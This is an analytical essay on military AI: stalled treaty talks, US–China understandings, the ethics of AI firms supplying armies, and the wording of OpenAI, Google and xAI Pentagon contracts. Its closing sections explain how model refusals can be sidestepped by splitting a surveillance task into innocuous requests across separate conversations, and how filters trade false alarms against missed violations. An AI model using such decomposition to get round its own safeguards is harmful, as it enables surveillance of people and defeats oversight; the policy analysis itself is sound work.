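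Support for voluntary principles has fallen as well. In 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the document from a summit on responsible military AI. The next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was attended by 85 countries, but only 35 signed its 20 principles on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing and clear chains of command. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 supporters, including Ukraine and three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan).

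Neither the United States nor China signed the joint declaration, although RSIS says both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. Rivalry between them was one cause, but delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026).

Most countries have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, but the resolutions are not binding. The UN disarmament committee passed them by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. When the full General Assembly adopted the first one, Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024).

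The best chance of a binding rule on autonomous weapons came in November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

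*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and that the members met informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters then weakened their own text to win over the two countries. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed. Supporters changed a "protocol" to an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

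The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as calling it an achievement, though one people could see as half full or half empty. The disarmament chief's description seems fairer, because Russia and the United States can still veto the result in 2028.

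The two governments gave different reasons. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban that narrow might not cover drones like the V2U.

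If the talks remain blocked, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that they are increasingly prepared to do so. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, but it might discourage their allies from buying or hosting the weapons.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Washington and Beijing made more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also promised a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel could help if one side's drone crossed a border by mistake,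 even if neither side had reduced its military AI programme.

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva talks ended, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

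The word "major" could exclude nearly everything that armies now do with autonomous weapons. A single drone that picks out a lorry is hardly a major action, and 10,000 such drones might not count either if each attack is separate. The understanding also would not have restricted the use of Maven in Iran, because officers approved the strikes. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

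The two governments' promise, though vague, still counts against the strongest version of the rivalry claim, because governments that wanted every kind of military AI on any terms would have no reason to make it. But it is weak evidence of restraint, since it requires neither government to give anything up and nobody can check whether they keep it.

### What is inevitable and what is not

All the major powers already have some military AI. Decision-support systems as a whole almost certainly won't be banned, because they are too useful and too similar to ordinary office software for an inspector to tell the difference. Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles and radars will probably spread too, at least while the war in Ukraine continues. It looks very unlikely that Russia and the United States will both accept the same binding limit before 2029.

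Major powers are more likely to forgo systems that give them little advantage. The clearest example is a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people might also be possible if armies can keep those that attack missiles and tanks, just as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers let them keep most of their lasers. But small drones that kill soldiers are far more useful in Ukraine than blinding lasers were in any war, so that precedent is only mildly encouraging.

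The major powers have even more choice about how fast they develop military AI. The Pentagon's aim of using new models within 30 days would make sense if a rival could exploit a delay of two or three months. It is hard to see how a rival could do that for most of the uses armies have found so far. Using that time for testing would also reduce the harm from accidents, which a country suffers whatever its rival does.

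Competition also explains little of how armies have used these systems. Hamas had nothing like Lavender, and no account of the war with Iran suggests that Iran had anything like Maven. The United States may one day have to fight China, which is a reason to own Maven and train with it. That does not justify attacking from old data or cutting the staff who protect civilians, even if, as a defender of the American campaign could argue, the United States has to practise at full speed. It could have checked its targets more carefully without China or Russia agreeing to anything, and Congress could still require it to do so.

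## Should an AI company work for the military, and on what conditions?

Even if the major powers keep building military AI, each company has to decide whether to help them. The decision depends partly on whether refusing would change what an army does. But helping with a wrong may itself be wrong, even if someone else would have helped instead.

### Four positions

Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, thinks technology companies have a duty to help the military. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, he and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" because it could not have succeeded without the country. If a US Marine asks for a better rifle, they write, "we should build it; and the same goes for software". They think soldiers shouldn't have to wait for these tools while the public debates whether a war is right. Karp has also warned that companies which destroy office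 jobs and refuse to help the military will end up nationalised. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, points out that Palantir had a more immediate worry, since its military products relied on Claude.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, holds much the same position for different reasons. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress writes the laws, agencies write the regulations, and no company may add policies of its own. He does want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications".

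Dario Amodei wants his company to serve the armed forces, except in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and the army lacks proper guardrails, but he adds that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He might therefore accept their use one day, but presumably not mass surveillance of Americans.

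The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 objected to all weapons work. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints their letter, which about 3,000 people signed. They asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". A Google executive had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once Google delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with both. They were largely right, since Maven now proposes targets.

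Some campaigners against autonomous weapons go further and want companies to refuse all military work. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), asks Google not to develop any military technology. By June 2018 it had 1,179 signatures, including that of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Taken literally, the request would rule out software for military hospitals. The advantage is that nobody would have to decide where analysing video ends and choosing targets begins.

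### Defending a democracy

Michael's best examples concern soldiers under attack. He told Pirate Wires (2026) about a swarm of hundreds of drones descending on a base at night, and about a missile barrage that leaves 90 seconds to respond. In both cases a person would be too slow. In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he asked "who could oppose" a laser that shoots down drones over sleeping soldiers. Few people would. A company that refused to help would leave those soldiers in more danger and spare hardly anyone, because the laser destroys machines.

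Amodei makes a similar argument about Ukraine, a democracy that uses partly autonomous drones against an invader. But a military can use a general-purpose model in wars other than the one that justified supplying it. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in a war on Iran that the United States and Israel had started, and Anthropic had no say in that decision. A critic writing in Common Dreams objects that the national purpose in Karp's book amounts to building killing machines for "an outmoded quest for global dominance".

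Asaro, a philosopher of technology, asked in 2018 whether a global company with billions of users should use its technology to strengthen one country's military. An American company could answer that it owes something special to the country whose laws and soldiers protect it. That seems reasonable, but the company would still have a duty to avoid helping to kill civilians elsewhere.

The duty to defend a democracy also has limits at home, because a company that helps a government watch its own voters may weaken the democracy it set out to protect. Alex Turner, a researcher who opposed Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand Trump makes.

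### Refusing an elected government

Others share Michael's view that companies shouldn't settle these matters. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes autonomous weapons policy as a question for governments and democracies, not vendors. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". This objection is harder for Anthropic to answer than Karp's, because it doesn't assume that the Pentagon is right. However, it also applies to a chief executive who agrees to everything the military asks for.

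Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something is different from overruling the buyer. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. A practice can also be legal without voters having approved it. Amodei's example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. This gap in the law mattered less when few analysts could read such records. AI can now assemble them into a profile of almost anyone, and Congress has not voted on whether to allow that.

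This reply gets weaker as a company becomes harder to replace. In early 2026, when Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings, Anthropic's terms worked almost like regulations. According to the BBC, eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had signed classified deals by October. No single company could then set policy by refusing. So when a company has the most power to change what an army does, it also has the weakest democratic claim to use that power.

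How a company refuses also matters, because a government can plan around fixed terms it accepted in advance, but not around a supplier that decides case by case. Michael says Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called this claim "patently false". He has a point that nobody can foresee every exception a department of three million people might need, but that is a reason to write the terms around a few clear uses rather than to have no terms.

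### If someone else will supply it anyway

Suppose an army wants targeting software for 36 months. If a careful supplier provides the model, errors would kill ten civilians a month, or 360 in all. If that supplier refuses, the expected number of deaths is the chance that another company takes the contract, times the months left after the delay, times the monthly deaths with that company's model. The table uses invented numbers.

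| Who replaces the careful supplier | Chance of replacement | Delay | Deaths per month | Expected deaths | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally careful company, at once | 100% | None | 10 | 360 | None |
| An equally careful company, later | 100% | 6 months | 10 | 300 | 60 fewer |
| A careless company, later | 100% | 6 months | 15 | 450 | 90 more |
| Perhaps a careless company, much later | 50% | 12 months | 15 | 180 | 180 fewer |

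If another company is certain to replace the careful supplier but needs six months to do so, refusing saves lives unless the replacement's software kills more than 12 civilians a month, 20% more than the careful supplier's. The example leaves out the errors people would make without the software and the lives it might save. If the software saved more people than it killed, the delay caused by refusing would lead to more deaths.

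The chance that Claude would be replaced was close to 100%. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that even small start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals. This was unsurprising given the interviews in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). None of the people interviewed at commercial AI firms called the ethics of military use an absolute deal breaker, and most said their own firm would accept any use the Pentagon required.

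A company that guarantees a smooth transition can't also count on disruption to slow an army down. The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon needed about eight months to remove Claude, which was built into several systems. But the Pentagon kept using Claude while it moved to other models. Amodei had offered to keep the models available "for as long as required" and to help with the handover. This protected soldiers who already relied on the software, but it also meant that the refusal hardly delayed military use of AI.

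It is unclear whether switching from Claude to other models saved lives, caused more deaths or made no difference, because nobody has published error rates that would show which model is safer in targeting. Michael told Vincent that people using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he had every reason to praise the replacements. Senator Mark Kelly told Michael that excluding Anthropic may have put American troops at risk if it was the best supplier, according to a hearing transcript published by Kelly's office. Neither man was talking about civilians killed by mistake.

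Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 didn't stop the project either, and Google has since signed a classified contract. One company's refusal seems to matter mainly when its product is rare or when the others refuse too. If seven other companies could step in, and each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is over 99%. Even if each had only a 10% chance, it would be about 52%.

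With so many possible suppliers, each can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own refusal would change nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes why this is a puzzle for anyone who judges acts only by their results. Each act seems to make no difference, but the results are bad when enough people act the same way. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, also considers indirect effects, writing that "acts of moral independence" help create a climate where social pressures are weaker. One refusal can therefore make the next one easier.

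Anthropic's case could make other companies more or less willing to refuse the Pentagon. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal, so customers may reward a refusal. But an appeals court has upheld Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), which may deter other suppliers from refusing.

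People who oppose refusal because someone else will do the work can't consistently argue that refusing also endangers soldiers. If an equally good supplier steps in at once, the country is just as well defended. Refusing can endanger soldiers only if the replacement is late or worse, and in those cases it also affects what the army can do.

### Is a careful supplier better than a careless one?

A company can use the third case in the table to justify staying, because a careless replacement would kill more people. This argument works only if the company's care affects what happens in combat. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* cites an interview in which Anthropic confirmed that its military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Different training may be sensible for military work, but it means the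 public can't judge the military models by the civilian ones.

Google may have even less influence. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI and to have no right to veto any use. Turner says senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and that it then quietly signed. Both accounts come from people who left in protest, and Google says it reviews such contracts under its AI principles. Still, a company that says it is more careful than other suppliers should be able to name something it has prevented.

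The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job researching them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored an important difference, that George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what the other chemist does.

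Objections of conscience fit employees better than companies. A company can hardly have a conscience, but asking staff to work against theirs is a real drawback. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that the engineer Sofia Liguori left over current military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. She said she had felt ashamed of working at Google. Her resignation probably won't change what the Pentagon does with Google's models, but it may still have been right.

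### When a supplier is complicit

A company can share the blame for a missile strike without firing the missile. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Under this definition, supplying software for a justified strike is not complicity, because the strike is not a wrong.

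*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for how much blame a helper bears:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew what it was contributing to. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has zero responsibility and so bears no blame. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. By this formula, a company that gave in only to such an order would be much less to blame than one that volunteered. A company can also be to blame without sharing the army's purpose, because shared purpose affects only the second half of the formula, and the first half can be above zero on its own.

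Being replaceable does not fully excuse a company. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some possible scenarios but not all. Their example is a backup assassin, who would have been needed if the first had missed. One of eight AI suppliers is in a similar position. Its contribution may be smaller than a sole supplier's, but it is not zero just because there are seven others.

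The formula also separates a model's developer from the integrator. According to the summary, a researcher who improves face recognition contributes to later harm, while consultants who install a biometric system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers. By analogy, Palantir, which built Maven to propose targets, is closer to any wrongful strike than Anthropic. OpenAI, which says it posts engineers with security clearance alongside military users, may also be closer than Anthropic. A supplier that gains more control through such an arrangement also bears more of the blame if it lets something wrong happen.

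A company that avoids learning how an army uses its model may still be responsible for that use. Lepora and Goodin hold a helper responsible for what it "could and should have known". But they also say that nobody should have known what they had no possible way to find out, and Anthropic can't see what happens on classified networks. It is better to judge the company at the time it signs, because it already knows that it won't be able to see how the model is used and can ask for someone else to check.

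Complicity can still be the best choice available. The review *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. Most suppliers have a weaker defense than Schindler, who could point to the people he had saved. But his example shows that a complicit company isn't automatically wrong to take part. It has "a case to answer", in the book's phrase, and should be able to say what good the work does.

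### Does taking part speed up the race?

Military contracts don't seem to be driving companies to build better models. Michael told a meeting of chipmakers and academics in February 2026 that at least four American AI companies were investing a trillion dollars between them over the next several years. The Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, less than 0.1% of that. If all these companies refused military work, they would probably still race one another for civilian customers.

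Companies affect how fast armies adopt AI models. They tailor the models to military tasks, and a rival that sees the results has more reason to hurry. If Anthropic slowed this race at all, it would be by accident, because Amodei wants the United States to win. He writes of the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

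In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger comes from cutting corners on safety. So a company that thinks the race is unavoidable can still insist on safety tests, though the Pentagon's aim of using new AI models within 30 days of release leaves little time for testing.

### Conditions worth asking for

Reliability testing has the broadest support. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rests on reliability, and a supplier that claims to be more careful than its rivals needs test results to prove it. The tests should cover the actual task, including in bad weather and with old data, and compare the errors of a whole team using the model with those of people working without it. Someone other than the supplier and the commander who wants the software should run them. Karp could accept this condition too, since Marines who ask for better weapons presumably want reliable ones.

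The main argument for requiring human judgement over the use of force is about responsibility. *Warfare* (2026) raises the worry that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law can't deter it. The person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame, but blaming them is fair only if they could have known what it would do. This requirement should therefore ensure that whoever approves the use of force has time and independent information. It should also apply to decision-support systems, which Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons doesn't cover. Michael's examples justify an exception for shooting down incoming missiles and drones.

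The case for defending democracies supports a ban on mass surveillance at home. Michael says that spying on Americans is "not our business". If so, the Pentagon would lose little by agreeing to a ban. The ban would need careful wording. According to the BBC, Google's contract excludes domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, and that wording might allow it with such oversight. People abroad have an interest in privacy too. One reason for a stricter rule at home is that a government can't use surveillance of foreigners to intimidate its own voters, but the argument from complicity applies wherever surveillance helps to kill the wrong person.

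A company that could be complicit in misuse of its AI, and that claims to be a careful supplier, needs to know how the military uses it, because the company can't correct a misuse it never hears about. Secrecy is a serious obstacle. Michael says Anthropic was "trying to get classified information" when one of its executives asked Palantir how Claude had been used in the Maduro raid. Anthropic denies his account of the exchange. But a company doesn't need the details of each raid. Inspectors with security clearance who don't report to the commanders could check the logs and tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the terms.

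A right to withdraw follows from the same arguments, since it lets a company stop contributing once it learns of a wrong. It also gives the other conditions some force, at least when the supplier is hard to replace. Soldiers need protection from a sudden shutdown, so the contract could require several months' notice and forbid withdrawal during an operation. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the government is drafting procurement rules that would make suppliers grant irrevocable rights to every lawful use. A company would then have to decide whether to supply each model before handing it over, when it knows least about how the army will use it.

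## Can a company control how the military uses its AI?

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025 without any government ordering it to. Even a supplier that keeps its conditions has to make sure the military follows them, often without being able to see what the military is doing.

### How long the companies' own limits lasted

Google made its promise under pressure from its staff, while it was helping Project Maven analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed the petition against the project, and dozens resigned a month later, in May. In June Google published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates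 "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

This promise was much narrower than the employees' demand that Google never build "warfare technology". A general-purpose model such as Gemini is not mainly for injuring people, so Google could have sold it to the Pentagon for office work without breaking the promise. Using Gemini to choose targets would have been much harder to justify.

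The 2025 version dropped the list. It kept a commitment to weigh benefits against risks and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In Google's *Responsible AI*, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that billions of people now used AI and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. Neither reason explains why Google dropped the weapons ban in particular. But the ban would have made it harder for Google to compete for military contracts, which other AI companies had begun to seek.

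OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024, when it removed those words in a general rewrite supposed to make its usage policy clearer. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), a spokesman gave a more concrete reason, that OpenAI wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company kept a ban on developing or using weapons. That December it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on protecting American soldiers from drones, and some OpenAI employees objected, according to GZERO Media.

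The old ban had not kept OpenAI's models out of the Pentagon. TechRadar reports that, according to several employees, the Pentagon was already using them in 2023 through Microsoft, which had its own licence to the technology.

Meta's terms for Llama, its open-weight model, also forbade military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) presented this as a way to help the United States win the global race. The announcement came days after news that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama despite the ban. According to GZERO Media, Meta said it had taken action against them, without saying what, and dismissed the use of one outdated model as irrelevant. The ban had probably deterred American agencies more than the Chinese researchers, because the agencies had reason to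 respect it.

Of the companies covered here, only Microsoft enforced a limit against a military customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired an outside law firm to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut the unit off from some services, including cloud storage and AI.

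By then, Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre. It reportedly did so within days of the Guardian's article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the text republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft could end its own contribution to the surveillance, but it could not stop Unit 8200 from continuing with another provider. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft also still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with other products.

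Staff protest seems to have lost some of its force since 2018. In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees published a protest letter, and hours later news broke that Google had signed a classified deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Google has kept some limits, though. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports.

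### What "any lawful use" allows

A contract should last longer than a usage policy, because one side cannot rewrite it alone. But its value depends on what it forbids, and the Pentagon insists on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own rules. xAI accepted this clause in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI and Google later agreed to similar wording. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" (The Decoder, *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). Anthropic had wanted bans that would apply even to lawful uses (Built In, *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*).

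The law forbids a lot, including deliberate attacks on civilians and most warrantless searches of homes, but it is much looser on the two uses that Anthropic refused.

No American statute bans autonomous weapons, nor does any treaty the United States has joined. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 regulates them, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The current version already lets a commander launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Using a model to help such a weapon choose whom to kill could therefore be lawful.

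The main gap on surveillance, as Amodei pointed out, is data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). An app that reports its user's position every few minutes can reveal where that person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

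A company that relies on the law to limit how the military uses its AI needs to know what the law allows, and even OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, got this wrong in public. When someone asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data.

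The Pentagon's own lawyers are also the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier is poorly placed to challenge them. The UN mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. If it was, any use of a model in the strike fell outside "lawful use". But the United States has not accepted the finding, and a supplier that doesn't know whether its model was used can hardly claim a breach of contract.

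### OpenAI's red lines and the wording of its contract

OpenAI says it has both an "all lawful purposes" clause and three red lines. The table compares the red lines with the contract clauses that OpenAI published in February and March 2026.

| OpenAI's public red line | What the published clauses forbid | What they may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans | Collecting Americans' data while spying on foreigners |
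| No directing of autonomous weapons | "Independently" directing them where law or policy requires human control | Directing them where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Making decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Automating decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The clauses on weapons and automated decisions add little to the law and the Pentagon's existing policy. The surveillance clause goes further: after criticism of the first version, OpenAI added language on 2 March that forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. If the Pentagon follows it, the clause will prevent some surveillance that would otherwise be lawful.

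The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the restriction. American agencies collect many Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. They call this "incidental collection" and consider it legal. In March 2013, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the National Security Agency (NSA) did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

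Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling files on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance", a word the published clauses do not define. Carson also doubts OpenAI's statement that intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use its models without a new agreement, because such a limit would rule out urgent intelligence work in the war with Iran. He co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the contract. Mulligan wrote that she was not obliged to share its language.

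OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on autonomous weapons refers to what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires and gives no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means the policy in force on the day of use.

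### What the released contract papers add

With help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept obtained documents that confirm parts of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work with the military. Its "System Oversight" section is blacked out, so the documents do not show whether OpenAI can inspect logs, block requests or only ask questions.

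The documents released on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is limited evidence of lax terms. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, the kind of contract that contains OpenAI's oversight section.

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" is also unresolved. The phrase comes from a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, where it describes special "Mission Models" for national security. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this text was only a draft. But The Intercept had asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, none of the released documents is marked as one, and a separate paper shows that both sides signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. The version of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining these models, but the text beneath it is blacked out. OpenAI may well have had the phrase removed, as it says,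 but the papers at least show that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse.

Some refusals would be a nuisance in legitimate military work. An analyst may need to translate a bomb-making manual found in a militant's house, and a public chatbot might decline. A model can therefore have a low refusal rate and still have had some safety training, and OpenAI says it does not supply models without such training. The important question is which requests the model still refuses, and neither side has published a list.

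All four suppliers' agreements from July 2025 mention refining models for problems in areas like intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that this casts doubt on Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines. The wording shows that both companies had agreed to work close to those lines, but it doesn't prove that either agreed to build autonomous weapons, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a mine-clearing robot.

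### Google's and xAI's looser terms

Google's classified contract has not been published in full, but The Information has reported some of its wording. According to the text quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate" human oversight. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" for a prohibition, and "should not" reads more like advice. The restriction also covers target selection, which makes it broader than OpenAI's wording, but it does not apply when the oversight counts as appropriate.

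Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety settings. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon can ask Google to remove a filter that gets in the way, but it would have to persuade OpenAI to do the same.

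Less is public about xAI. Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and its report mentioned no exceptions. Terms may also vary among the other suppliers. One said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

A company with a looser contract does not always accept more work. Google left the drone-swarm contest, while OpenAI joined a competing team. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes OpenAI's part as translating spoken commands into digital instructions, a role the company considers consistent with its usage policy.

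### Refusals, filters and the company's own cloud

The public version of ChatGPT refused to rank targets for drone strikes when The Intercept asked it to. Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. These refusals work even on a classified network where the developer can see nothing. But the model has only the text it is given, so a request to rank 12 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers looks the same whether an officer will check the list or software will send it straight to a drone.

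Surveillance is just as hard to recognise. Suppose an analyst wants to identify everyone who attended a protest. He could ask the model for the phones that were near it, then for the addresses where those phones are at night, and then for the names registered at those addresses. Each request resembles ordinary data work, and if he starts a new conversation each time, the model won't connect them.

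Filters, which OpenAI calls classifiers, are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A company can update them without retraining the model and can design them to look for patterns across many conversations. Their main weakness is that false alarms can outnumber real ones, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 permitted requests would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which only 90 would be real.

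If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, perhaps including some from troops under fire. If it only raised alarms, and each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 23 people with security clearance working eight-hour days. The company could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but more forbidden requests would get through.

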